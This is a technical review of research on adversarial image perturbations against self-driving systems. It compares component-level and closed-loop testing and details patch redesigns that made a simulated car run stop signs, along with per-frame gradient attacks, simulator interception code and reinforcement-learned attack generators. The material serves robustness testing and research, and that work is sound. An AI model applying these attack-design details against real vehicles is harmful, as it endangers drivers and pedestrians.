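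The counts also depend on the two thresholds. To make the thresholds comparable, Ul Haq and colleagues calculated the steering error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour, and got about 2.5 degrees. That figure is right for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, but a car whose front wheels stay turned follows a curve. With a typical wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a constant error of 2.5 degrees at the front wheels moves the car about 4 metres sideways in that time, and 0.6 degrees is enough to move it one metre. On this calculation, the offline threshold was about four times too high, which inflates the number of missed violations and makes it more likely that every "large" error leads to a violation.

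The paper reports that halving the offline threshold does not change its conclusions. The rank correlation between the two scores is better evidence because it does not depend on a threshold. It was positive but below 0.5 for all three networks.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which testing on recorded images would suffice. They ran more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation, and used a rule-learning program to predict from each scenario's attributes whether the two tests would agree. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71 percent accuracy. The rules also differed from network to network, so a rule learned on one would be little help with another.

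### How steering errors accumulate and cancel

In one of the scenarios, the network's error stayed below 1 degree on every recorded image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. A simple model of the car's motion shows how this can happen. Let $q_t$ be the steering error at step $t$, in radians, $\psi_t$ the resulting error in heading, and $y_t$ the sideways offset. For small angles,

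$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \frac{v\,\Delta}{\ell}\,q_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + v\,\Delta\,\psi_{t+1},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta$ the length of a step and $\ell$ the wheelbase. Steering errors add up in the heading, and heading errors add up in the offset.

A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour and processing 20 images per second moves about 40 centimetres between images. If the network errs by 1 degree to the right on every image, the car is about 1.7 metres off course after 2.7 seconds. If the error alternates between 1 degree right and 1 degree left, the car is off by 3 centimetres. The average absolute error is 1 degree in both cases because it ignores the direction of each error. A single large error also does little harm, because it turns the car only slightly before the network can correct its steering on the next image.

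The recorded images can't show whether the network corrects its errors, because they come from the autopilot's drive, which stays near the lane centre. Once the network has drifted half a metre, it receives images that the offline test didn't include. If it steers back from there, a constant bias will leave it only a little off centre, but if it misreads the unfamiliar view, it will drift further. If the network only warns a human driver, there is no feedback, and Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline testing to be enough.

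In their replication study, *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) dispute the claim that offline tests can't detect accumulating errors. They object that the autopilot and the network follow different paths, so the autopilot's steering angle is often wrong for the image the network receives. They also object to averaging the error over the whole drive, because the error that matters occurs shortly before the car leaves its lane.

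Stocco and colleagues therefore took the images from just before each failure, found the most similar training image for each, and used its steering angle as the correct answer. With these changes, offline error mostly matched driving failure, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car, and offline errors built up before most failures.

This finding supports using offline error to diagnose failures more than to predict them, because a tester can only pick out the images that precede a failure after the car has failed in a closed-loop run. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared offline scores on images recorded in advance with closed-loop scores across several simulated towns, and found even weaker correlations than earlier studies had. Giving more weight to errors on images about which the network is uncertain raised the correlation by 13 percent in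 CARLA, which fits the idea that a few difficult moments determine whether a drive succeeds.

### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

For detection, the mismatch was in the opposite direction. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) reported in a poster, *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, that two published stop-sign attacks had no effect on a complete driving system. The full study a year later tested three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) on four detectors.

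Wang and colleagues printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them on a real road, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of the nine distance bands. None of the attacks' source code was available, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and used images supplied by SIB's inventors. Their version of RP2 had a success rate of 61.0 percent under the original test conditions, close to the published 63.5 percent.

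The next tests ran in the SVL simulator. The simulated car received the true position of the sign, and the test program randomly deleted detections at the rate measured for each distance. The remaining detections went to an object tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and standard controllers.

The first percentage column below gives the attack's average success, and the second gives the average of the paper's figures for the unaltered sign, calculated the same way.

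| Detector and attack | Altered sign missed, all distances | Unaltered sign missed, all distances | Altered sign detected at 15–20 m | Unaltered sign detected at 15–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 71.2% | 66% | 34.6% | 31.3% |
| YOLO v3, SIB | 53.1% | 44% | 90.4% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 53.3% | 44% | 87.3% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 41.0% | 26% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

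None of the five attacks made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The SIB attack on YOLO v3, for example, failed because the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and the car needs about 15 metres to brake from 30 miles per hour. The tracker starts a track after a few consecutive detections and deletes it only after several consecutive misses, so occasional misses did not make it lose the sign. As with YOLO v2, most of the attack's apparent success was due to the sign being far away, in this case more than 25 metres.

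Wang and colleagues say the zeros apply where the car stops reliably at an unaltered sign. Their later results leave out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour and YOLO v3 at 35, which would suggest the car did not stop reliably in those cases, but their first table lists no violations of the unaltered sign for any detector at any speed. Unreliable stopping is more plausible for YOLO v2, which never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, about the distance the car needs to stop from 35 miles per hour, so only that detector's result at 25 is secure.

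### What random misses leave out

Deleting detections at random assumes each miss is independent of the last. Apollo's tracker, for instance, deletes an object after six consecutive misses. At a miss rate of 9.6 percent, the chance that six given frames are all misses is less than one in a million. But real misses tend to cluster, because consecutive frames show almost the same view. The miss rate could also be 9.6 percent if glare hid the sign throughout the 15-to-20-metre band on about one approach in ten. At 30 miles per hour and 20 images per second, the car spends about seven frames in that band, enough for the tracker to delete the sign and the car to run it.

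Clustered misses can also help the car. A detector that finds a sign in only 7 percent of frames, independently each time, will almost never produce the four consecutive detections that Apollo's tracker needs to start a track, but the tracker starts one easily if the same detections come in an unbroken run. Correlated misses would therefore make weak attacks more dangerous than in this simulation and strong attacks less dangerous. The videos contained the order of the misses, but the simulation used only their rates. Rendering the altered sign in the simulator, or replaying the recorded misses in sequence, would have preserved that order.

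Real driving systems may also keep more in memory than this tracker did. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial traffic-sign recognition and found that published attacks succeeded much less often than expected. The paper describes a design that, once it has detected a sign, stores the sign's type and location until the car has finished reacting to it. Misses after the first detection then have no effect, even if they are clustered.

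### Redesigning the attack around the car

Wang and colleagues then used the vehicle and the driving system to redesign the attacks, an approach they call SysAdv. It changes how a patch is trained in two ways.

The first concerns the sizes at which the sign appears during training. Designers usually drew these sizes uniformly from a range. But a sign of height $L$ at distance $D$ has image height $s = fL/D$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If the car approaches at speed $v$ and records $\eta$ images per second, the number of frames per unit of image height is

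$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}.$$

During an approach, a sign appears at twice a given image height in only a quarter as many frames, so most frames show a small sign. SysAdv samples sign sizes from this distribution.

The second change limits training to distances that can affect the outcome. The lower limit is the braking distance, because failing to detect the sign any closer than that comes too late to matter. The upper limit is the distance beyond which the detector rarely detects even an unaltered sign. The narrower range also makes a patch easier to optimise.

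The table gives the share of ten runs in which the car ran the sign.

| Detector and attack | Speed (mph) | Original attack | New size distribution only | New distance range only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 25 | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 30 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
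| YOLO v5, FTE | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 35 | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, the car ran the sign in 43 of 60 runs, which is the increase of about 70 percentage points that the paper reports. For YOLO v5 at the lowest speed, a further adjustment that smoothed the patch raised the rate from zero to 10 percent.

The component-level results barely predict these outcomes. For YOLO v2, the new size distribution alone raised the average miss rate only from 71.2 to 74.2 percent, but the share of runs with a violation rose from 0 to 90 percent. The increase that mattered was within the critical range of distances, where the miss rate rose from 33.1 to 54.7 percent. For YOLO v5 with both changes, the miss rates were the same at 30 and 35 miles per hour, but the share of runs with a violation rose from 80 to 100 percent because a faster car has to start braking earlier.

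Even the original attacks sometimes caused violations. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE test on YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour, keeping the same detector and patch but braking more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6. The unmodified attack then caused violations in 20 to 50 percent of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the gently braking car ran an unaltered sign, so some of these failures may be due to the detector's short range.

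They also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from a detector. The original pattern led to a collision in about 47 percent of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and the redesigned pattern did so in 82 percent. The finding that earlier attacks had no system-level effect therefore applies only to stop signs and a hard-braking car.

Another simulation produced the opposite result for stop signs. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a car in CARLA reached its target speed before the sign came within detection range, then braked when the detector found the sign. It stopped at the unaltered sign. Several published attacks delayed detection, and because the car had little distance to spare, it braked too late and passed the sign.

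### Whether a large component error guarantees a failure

Ul Haq et al. found that large offline errors almost always led to violations, while Wang et al. found average miss rates of up to 71.2 percent with no violations. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the tested components do.

A steering network's output directly controls the steering, so an average error of several degrees over a whole drive usually means the car was steering wrongly for much of it. A missed detection does not command the car directly, and it can be harmless if the tracker compensates for it or the car still has enough distance to react. The rule that large errors lead to violations therefore does not extend to detection with tracking.

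Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) report in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* that testing on recorded images isn't dependable for steering either. They applied non-adversarial image and LiDAR disturbances, such as rain, blur and noise, to recorded data and then to the live sensors of a full-size Volkswagen on a public street. A network similar to those in the earlier studies steered the car from camera images at 20 kilometres per hour. Simulated raindrops caused a mean squared steering error of 0.80 on the recorded images, equivalent to about 50 degrees at the steering wheel, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. Pixelation caused an error of only 0.10, but the car oversteered and failed after 72 percent of the route.

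The same car with a modular LiDAR system showed a similar mismatch between detection and driving. The system kept an average of 74 percent of its usual detections under one method of thinning out the laser points and completed the route at the highest severity, but it kept 97 percent under another method and collided. During the drives, parked vehicles briefly vanished from the system's output and reappeared. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even short gaps may have caused collisions, and an average miss rate doesn't show when misses cluster this way. They ran 119 drives, roughly one per setting, so any single pass or failure could be chance, but the mismatch occurs across many disturbances.

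Other recent work addresses the need for system-level tests but does not repeat the original comparison. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to test on hardware in a closed loop. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for object detectors, measures whether a car in CARLA stops before the line, on or just past it, or not at all. One version of the defence has trouble at high speed because the car passes the sign before the camera has captured enough frames to establish a track. Higher speed can therefore strengthen an attack or weaken a defence even when the detector's accuracy on each frame is unchanged.

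Testers have to choose which perturbations to simulate because closed-loop runs are slow, with some of the PreScan scenarios taking 20 to 30 minutes each. They could rank the perturbations on recorded images and simulate only the worst, but in the Volkswagen tests this would have ranked raindrops well above pixelation.

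## Perturbing each camera frame while the simulator runs

A tester places a program between the simulator's camera and the driving software to recompute a perturbation as the car moves. At every simulation step, the program receives the new image, alters it and passes it on.

### One simulator step in code

The loop below runs one drive. `PERTURB` is the perturbation generator, and pixel values run from 0 to 255.

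```
reset the simulator to a chosen start and random seed
δ ← 0
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    z       ← image rendered from the current state
    u_clean ← output of a copy of the driving software on z
    δ       ← PERTURB(z, δ)          # no value beyond ±ε
    z_adv   ← clip(z + δ, 0, 255)
    u       ← output of the driving software on z_adv
    apply u to the car
    advance the simulator by one step
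    log the state, u_clean, u, z_adv − z, lane offset, collisions
    stop if the car has crashed, finished or run out of time
```

Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, built such a test for Learning by Cheating, a driving network that takes a front-camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left". The network outputs waypoints, and a simple controller turns them into steering, throttle and braking. Piazzesi and colleagues added two lines of code to the function that computes each command, replacing the original image with an altered one before the network receives it.

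Sahu and colleagues took their attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM originally developed. The library's attack function accepts only an image, so they supplied the speed and the route instruction through global variables, and both stayed correct throughout. They also left the other sensors unaffected, which let them assess how sensitive a driving agent is to its cameras alone.

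The search for a perturbation may run the driving software many times on trial images. If the software keeps information from earlier frames, as an object tracker does, these trials must run on a copy of the software. Otherwise it would treat every trial image as the next frame of the drive.

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on where the program intercepts the image. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tested small physical vehicles and altered the image after the software had cropped and normalised it. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 1 in normalised units, which corresponds to about 57 of the 255 brightness levels.

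### Repeated gradient steps within a frame

The fast gradient sign method takes one step per frame. Its gradient describes the loss $J$ close to the unaltered image and may be misleading once every pixel value has moved by $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, use it against recent driving planners. In the notation used here, each step is

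$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big[\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta J\big)\Big],$$

where $k$ counts the steps within one frame and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the perturbation to the permitted range by cutting any value above $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ and any value below $-\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$.

Bouzidi and colleagues take 20 steps of 2/255 and limit the total change in each pixel value to 8/255. A pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. If the sign later changes, the value moves back, an adjustment that a single-step attack can't make.

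An iterative attack's steps have to be large enough, taken together, to cross the permitted range. In the physical-vehicle experiments, the attack started from random values within ±1 and took ten steps of 0.01. The gradient could move each value by at most 0.1, so most of the perturbation was random noise. The attack changed the steering by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.27 for a single gradient-sign step. But there was no run using random noise of the same size, so the difference doesn't show that iterating helped.

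Consecutive frames are nearly alike, so a generator can save steps by starting from the previous frame's perturbation instead of from zero. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on an object tracker, a network that follows one object through a video. The goal was to make the tracker report a position the tester had chosen.

| Attack | Steps per frame | Time per frame | Success rate | Mean change per pixel value |
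|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step on each frame | 1 | 56 ms | 8.0% | 1.24 |
| Ten steps from scratch on each frame | 10 | 326 ms | 69.6% | 5.88 |
| Ten steps on a random tenth of frames, reused in between | 0.95 | 39 ms | 17.8% | 5.96 |
| SPARK, building on earlier frames | 2.25 | 62 ms | 78.9% | 1.04 |

SPARK succeeded more often than the ten-step attack in a fifth of the time, with a much smaller perturbation. The third row roughly shows how quickly a perturbation loses its effect as the view changes, which in the lane-keeping example determined whether a planned sequence worked. Reusing each pattern until the next selected frame, ten frames later on average, lost about three quarters of the successes. A steering network might be more or less sensitive to changes of view than a tracker.

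If the generator starts from the previous perturbation, $\delta_t$ depends on earlier images as well as the current one. The tester then has to reset the stored perturbation at the start of each run, or one drive would influence the next. Trained generators avoid repeated gradient steps by producing each perturbation in a single pass through a network.

### Losses that need no correct answer

A live drive has no recorded steering angle to serve as the correct answer. An obvious substitute is the network's own output on the unaltered image, with the squared difference from it as the loss:

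$$J = \big(\pi(z_t + \delta) - \pi(z_t)\big)^2$$

At $\delta = 0$, however, the difference is zero and so is the gradient. A single gradient-sign step from there does nothing, so the search has to start from random noise. The left and right losses of Wu and colleagues avoid the problem because they don't depend on that difference.

*A Compositional Simulation Framework for Testing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Nader, Hatab and colleagues) uses a "target generator" to produce the labels for attacking an object detector. It runs the detector on the unaltered image and treats every detection scoring above 0.5 as correct. The attack then raises the detector's classification error relative to these labels, leaving out errors in the boxes' positions. If the detector misses a sign in the unaltered image, the labels omit it. Raising the error can then make the detector find the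 sign, which would improve the car's driving.

Bouzidi and colleagues define their loss by the behaviour that the planner proposes. The planners they attack choose among thousands of candidate paths, or a smaller set in one case, by giving each a score. One part of the loss rewards a path that drifts sideways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |y_t| + \mu \max_t |y_t|$$

In this formula, $y_t$ is the planned sideways position at future time $t$, and $\mu$ weights the largest excursion. The other parts reward sudden braking and driving ahead without steering around anything. These aims partly conflict, so their weights influence which kind of failure the attack produces.

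The planner chooses the highest-scoring path, a step that has no useful gradient. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore use a score-weighted average of all candidate paths during the search, but evaluate the planner with its actual choice. The attack led to collisions in 25.8 to 50.7 percent of scenarios, depending on the planner. These figures come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a path planned from recorded images instead of letting the planner drive on and receive new ones.

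### When the simulator waits for the attack

Because the simulator waits in synchronous mode, the test is a stress test rather than a model of an attacker working in real time.

With the same knowledge and the same $\varepsilon$, the best attack with unlimited computation sets an upper bound on the harm an attacker with a deadline could do, although any actual search only approximates that bound. Staying in lane under a long, well-designed search is better evidence of a car's robustness than staying in lane under a single gradient step.

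The attack by Bouzidi and colleagues takes one to two seconds per image on an ordinary graphics card, which is too slow for any realistic deadline. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 13 to 27 metres in that time, compared with about 80 centimetres in the 62 milliseconds SPARK takes.

An attacker who can't compute perturbations as fast as the camera produces frames must either apply perturbations made for older images or hold back frames until the perturbations are ready. In physical-vehicle experiments, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* measured how much holding back frames slowed processing. The iterative attack increased processing time by 3,360 percent and cut the frame rate by 68.5 percent, even though it ran on only every third frame. A single gradient-sign step increased processing time by 23.8 percent and cut the frame rate by 21.1 percent.

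A lower frame rate alone can disturb the driving, so a real-time test needs a control run with the same delay and no perturbation. The study included a similar control, in which artificial delays cut the frame rate by 75.4 percent but changed the steering by only 0.07, so delay alone doesn't explain the 0.42 change under the iterative attack. However, the vehicles travelled at only 1 to 2 metres per second, and a car at road speed would go much further between frames. The experiments also did not measure lane departures or collisions.

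Synchronous mode also hides the delay added by a slow defence, because the simulator waits for the system to respond. Nader and colleagues trained a network to remove perturbations from images before they reach the detector. Detection took about 44 milliseconds alone and 94 to 150 milliseconds with this defence.

### Steering deviation in the Udacity simulator

The end-to-end network that Wu and his co-authors attacked was designed by NVIDIA. It has about 2.9 million parameters and takes images from a single front camera. They trained it on about 8,000 images from the Udacity simulator to imitate human driving. They also trained versions for Gazebo, a robot simulator, and for a small real robot. They report that all three versions were vulnerable, but the published measurements come from the Udacity simulator.

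The simulator sends each image to a server, which perturbs it, runs the driving network and returns a steering command. The tester selects the attack on a web page. Each perturbation is a single gradient-sign step using the left or right loss. The attack processed 20 to 30 frames per second on a laptop processor that was also running the simulator, and 600 to 700 on a graphics card. At those speeds, it could roughly keep pace with a camera without making the simulator wait.

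For comparison, Wu and colleagues also tested their universal perturbation (the constant pattern prepared from a driving record) and random noise that changed each pixel value by the same amount. The table gives the mean absolute change in steering over 800 attacks, on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Strength ($\varepsilon$) | Per-frame perturbation | Universal perturbation | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
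| 0.1 | 0.1448 | 0.0373 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.4779 | 0.1109 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.7329 | 0.1294 | 0.0048 |
| 4 | 1.4895 | 0.1131 | 0.0150 |
| 8 | 2.4469 | 0.1275 | 0.0278 |

The strengths appear to be measured on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The paper gives the size limit as an L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) of 8/255. But changing all 153,600 input values by that amount gives an L2 norm 392 times as large, so the limit only makes sense if it applies to each value separately.

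At strength 1, the per-frame perturbation changed the steering about four times as much as the universal one and about 240 times as much as noise. Even at strength 0.1, it changed the steering more than the universal perturbation did at any strength. However, the values at the highest strengths overstate the physical effect, because a mean change of 2.4469 exceeds the maximum possible change of 2, from full left to full right.

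The universal perturbation hardly improved beyond strength 1. Wu and his co-authors explain that a stronger pattern raises the output on some images and lowers it on others. The training procedure may also contribute, because it adjusts the pattern only for images on which the network doesn't yet steer in the attacker's chosen direction, and stops once it does. The per-frame attack has no such stopping point and pushes the steering as far as one step allows. Because the two attacks had different objectives, the gap between 0.4779 and 0.1109 doesn't measure the benefit of updating the perturbation. A constant pattern trained to produce the largest possible change might have come closer to the per-frame result.

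Steering deviation compares two outputs of the network for the same image, so it is a component-level result even when the test runs in a simulator, and it doesn't measure how often the car crashes. Wu and his co-authors report that the per-frame attack took the car off the road within several seconds and that the universal perturbation made sharp corners difficult. They describe the driving only in words, without giving the number of drives or how many ended off the road.

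The departures are plausible because steering errors in a constant direction accumulate. But the generator takes only the current frame as input and does not optimize over future frames, so its perturbations may still be less harmful than the worst case.

### Collisions under attack in CARLA

Piazzesi and his co-authors counted driving outcomes on four routes in two simulated towns with other cars and pedestrians. They ran each route 30 times without an attack and 30 times with each of four attacks. A run ended when the car reached its destination, collided or ran out of time.

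| Attack | Completed | Collisions | Timeouts | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 19 | 5 | 28 of 417 |
| Spatial transformation | 97 | 18 | 5 | 26 of 420 |
| HopSkipJump | 62 | 56 | 2 | 162 of 339 |
| NewtonFool | 20 | 99 | 1 | 156 of 227 |
| Basic iterative method | 0 | 120 | 0 | None reached |

The basic iterative method takes repeated gradient-sign steps, here up to 20 per frame. In every run the car immediately turned right, ran off the road and hit something. The difference between 19 and 120 collisions is too large to be chance. But the permitted change was also large. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual for such networks, the limit of 0.2 equals 51 brightness levels, more than six times the limit that Bouzidi and colleagues used.

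Piazzesi and colleagues didn't test a constant pattern or random noise of the same size. Since the car turned the same way in every run, a constant pattern might have been enough to cause these crashes.

HopSkipJump uses only the network's outputs. It starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it while keeping the output wrong, so it searches for the smallest harmful change rather than the largest steering error. Under this attack, the waypoints kept changing direction, and the car drove worst in curves and bad weather. About half of the runs still finished, perhaps because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. NewtonFool, which follows gradients to lower the network's confidence in its original prediction, also made the car unstable and caused many more collisions.

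The spatial transformation could shift the image by up to 80 percent of its size and rotate it by up to 160 degrees, yet the car drove as well as it did without an attack. A network would hardly drive normally on images turned almost upside down, so the attack probably left most images almost unchanged. Logging the difference between the original and altered images would show whether it did. Without that log, a tester can wrongly conclude that the car is robust when the attack had no effect on the images.

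The car also crashed without an attack, so the clean runs are needed to interpret the collisions under attack. One rainy route accounted for 13 of the 19 clean-run collisions. Under HopSkipJump, the car had 26 collisions in 30 runs on that route, twice the clean number, but on the easiest route it had 3, compared with 2 in the clean runs. Counts of traffic offences can also mislead. Under the basic iterative method, the car ran no red lights because it always crashed before reaching a light.

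### Co-simulation frameworks

Some testers connect several simulators that each compute part of the loop, and synchronise their clocks. Nader and colleagues used a Siemens product to link CARLA with a separate model of the vehicle's dynamics and a detector for speed-limit signs. In one mode, the car's speed follows the detected limit, so a misread sign changes how the car drives.

The published results, however, come from held-out images rather than drives. Precision in the table is the share of detections on attacked images that match a detection on the unaltered image. Recall is the share of the original detections that remain after the attack.

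| Test images | Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 from CARLA | One gradient step | 73.2% | 86.0% |
| 304 from CARLA | Repeated steps | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| 803 real photographs | One gradient step | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| 803 real photographs | Repeated steps | 0.3% | 8.4% |

Attacks with repeated steps degraded detection far more than one-step attacks on both sets. The detectors for the two sets were trained separately, so the table doesn't show whether simulated images are harder to attack than real ones.

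On the CARLA images, the figures for the iterative attack imply about 16 detections for every original one, so the detector mostly reported signs that weren't there. If a car obeys detected speed limits, a false sign could raise or lower its speed, but a tracker might discard detections that don't persist from frame to frame. Nader and colleagues could have used the framework to measure which of these happens, but they report no speeds, collisions or other driving outcomes.

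*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali et al., 2025) connects CARLA to the traffic simulator SUMO and to Artery, which simulates radio messages between vehicles. Artery provides the master clock. At each step, Artery advances SUMO, the framework copies the vehicles' positions between SUMO and CARLA, and then Artery sends the vehicles' messages. Because the simulators advance together, a sensor reading and a radio message with the same time stamp describe the same moment.

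The framework includes attacks that alter LiDAR points, radio messages and satellite positions. Anagnostopoulos and his co-authors left camera attacks for future work. To test the LiDAR attacks, they recorded 3,000 frames from five minutes of simulated driving. Moving each laser point by up to 10 centimetres, using 40 gradient steps per frame, reduced an object detector's average precision to 73.2 percent of its normal value. Adding 300 false points reduced it to 78.5 percent, and removing the most influential 1 percent of points reduced it to 91.8 percent. The simulators that produced the data can run in step with driving software, but no simulated car acted on the altered detections, so these are component-level results from recorded data.

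## Perturbation generators that use the vehicle's state

A gradient-sign generator receives only the current image, so it disturbs the steering as much on an empty road as next to a parked lorry and can't time its attack. A generator that also receives the vehicle's state, or an estimate of it, can choose which error to cause and when. But such an attack may work simply because its perturbation is stronger. Measuring what the state contributes requires a control run with the same kind of perturbation but without the state, and few studies include one.

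### Where the state comes from

The exact state that a generator can read from the simulator is privileged information, which an attacker on a real road would not have. Using it makes for a demanding stress test because estimation errors can't weaken the attack, but it may also produce a higher success rate than an attacker with imperfect information could achieve.

Using privileged state reduces a test's realism less if the generator needs it only in training. Yoon and colleagues calculate rewards during training from simulated positions, speeds and collisions, but the trained generator receives only camera images. Their test represents an attacker who can train the generator beforehand on a good simulation of the vehicle.

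A generator that estimates the vehicle's state from the image stream needs access only to the camera feed, which it has to alter anyway. But if the attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the car withstood it or the state estimate was wrong. Training a second generator on the true state would help distinguish these cases.

A tester can also measure the car's motion from outside, for example with a camera on another simulated vehicle. This represents an attacker with no access to the car's software. The measurement works only while the car is in view, and it does not reveal the software's memory or planned path.

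*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes access to quantities that the driving software calculates, such as the distance to the car ahead. These are convenient, but the attack falsifies that distance. Once the attack starts, a tester therefore needs a distance estimate that it doesn't affect, such as one from a copy of the network that receives the unaltered images.

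### An image network, a state estimator and a policy

Yoon and colleagues tested vehicles that follow a car instead of keeping to a lane. The following vehicle is a drone in two of the three scenarios and a car in the third. A detector draws a box around the target car, and the guidance software moves the vehicle to keep the box in the middle of the image and close to a set size. A false box on the left therefore makes the vehicle turn left, and a box that is too small makes it move closer.

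The generator consists of three networks, which run in this order at each step:

$$a_t = \mu(h_t), \qquad \delta_t = \alpha\, W(z_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = R(h_t, z_t, a_t)$$

The policy $\mu$ chooses a high-level command $a_t$. The image network $W$ turns the current image and the command into a perturbation, which the factor $\alpha$ scales. The state estimator $R$ then updates its memory $h_t$, which stands in for the vehicle state.

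The command specifies where in the image the detector should report a car. The detector has five possible boxes at each point of a 14-by-14 grid, so the policy chooses among 980 places. The image network's training loss falls when the detector reports a car at the chosen place, and rises with detections elsewhere and with large changes to the image. The director and actor in the Atari experiments divide the work the same way.

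The state estimator learns by predicting the next camera image from earlier images and commands, without ever receiving the vehicle's position or speed. To predict how quickly the target will grow in the view, its memory has to contain something equivalent to the vehicle's speed. However, the training error is averaged over all pixels, so a small, distant target contributes little to it, and accurate predictions of the scenery don't guarantee a good estimate of the motion.

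The policy learns by reinforcement learning, with the help of a fourth network, the critic, which runs only during training. The critic estimates the total future reward from giving a particular command in a given situation, and training shifts the policy towards commands with high estimates. In the car scenario, the attacker received a reward of 100 points for causing a collision.

Training these networks together is difficult because each learns from data that the others influence. The critic's estimates apply only to the current policy. The policy's commands work only as well as the image network carries them out, and a change in the image network alters the drives from which the state estimator learns. Yoon and colleagues therefore update the networks at different speeds, with step sizes $s$ ordered as

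$$s_{\text{image}} \ll s_{\text{estimator}} \ll s_{\text{policy}} \ll s_{\text{critic}} .$$

In theory, the ratio of each step size to the next should tend to zero as training continues. The critic then learns as if all the other networks were fixed, and the policy learns as if the estimator and image network were fixed.

### Why a trained network replaces optimisation on every frame

Let $L$ be the attacker's loss on one image, which is low when the detector reports the false box. Per-frame optimisation searches for the best perturbation of each new image separately. Training instead searches once for network parameters $\theta$ that work well on average over many stored images and commands:

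$$\min_{\delta}\; L(\delta;\, z_t, a_t) \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\alpha W_\theta(z,a);\, z, a)\big].$$

After training, the network took 7.0 milliseconds per image, while ten rounds of per-frame optimisation took 307.5 on the same desktop computer. The simulated vehicle processed ten images per second, so only the trained network was fast enough. The network was also at least as accurate, with an average loss of 17.2 compared with 19.5 for per-frame optimisation. More rounds of optimisation would probably have lowered the 19.5.

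A simulator in synchronous mode could pause for per-frame optimisation, but the policy has to learn from many runs. In one of the drone scenarios, it took 2,000 runs. If each run had 200 images, generating the perturbations would take about 47 minutes with the trained network and 34 hours with per-frame optimisation.

Yoon and colleagues ran each scenario ten times with the attack and ten times without it. In the car scenario, the attacker's average score rose from 1.48 to 70.9, which is consistent with seven collisions in ten runs. In that scenario and one of the drone scenarios, every attacked run scored higher than every normal run.

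These results show that the attack works, but not why. The driving tests do not compare the attack with a constant pattern, random noise or a generator without the state estimator. The image network might have done as much harm with a policy that always placed the false box in the same corner.

### Learning when to perturb

In *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, the same three researchers added a switch that decides at each step whether to use the perturbation. They also moved to a newer detector, YOLOv5, and let the command set the false box's position, width and height. The state estimator, previously the second slowest network to train, became the fastest to train.

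The switch uses two further networks that predict the image network's loss. One predicts it from the memory $h_t$ alone, and the other from the memory and the command $a_t$. The generator perturbs the image if

$$\tilde L_1(h_t, a_t) < \tilde L_0(h_t),$$

which means that this command should fool the detector better than the average command would in the same situation. The tildes mark random samples, so the switch sometimes goes either way when the predictions are uncertain. The rule considers how well the attack is likely to work on the detector, and leaves out how dangerous an error would be at that moment.

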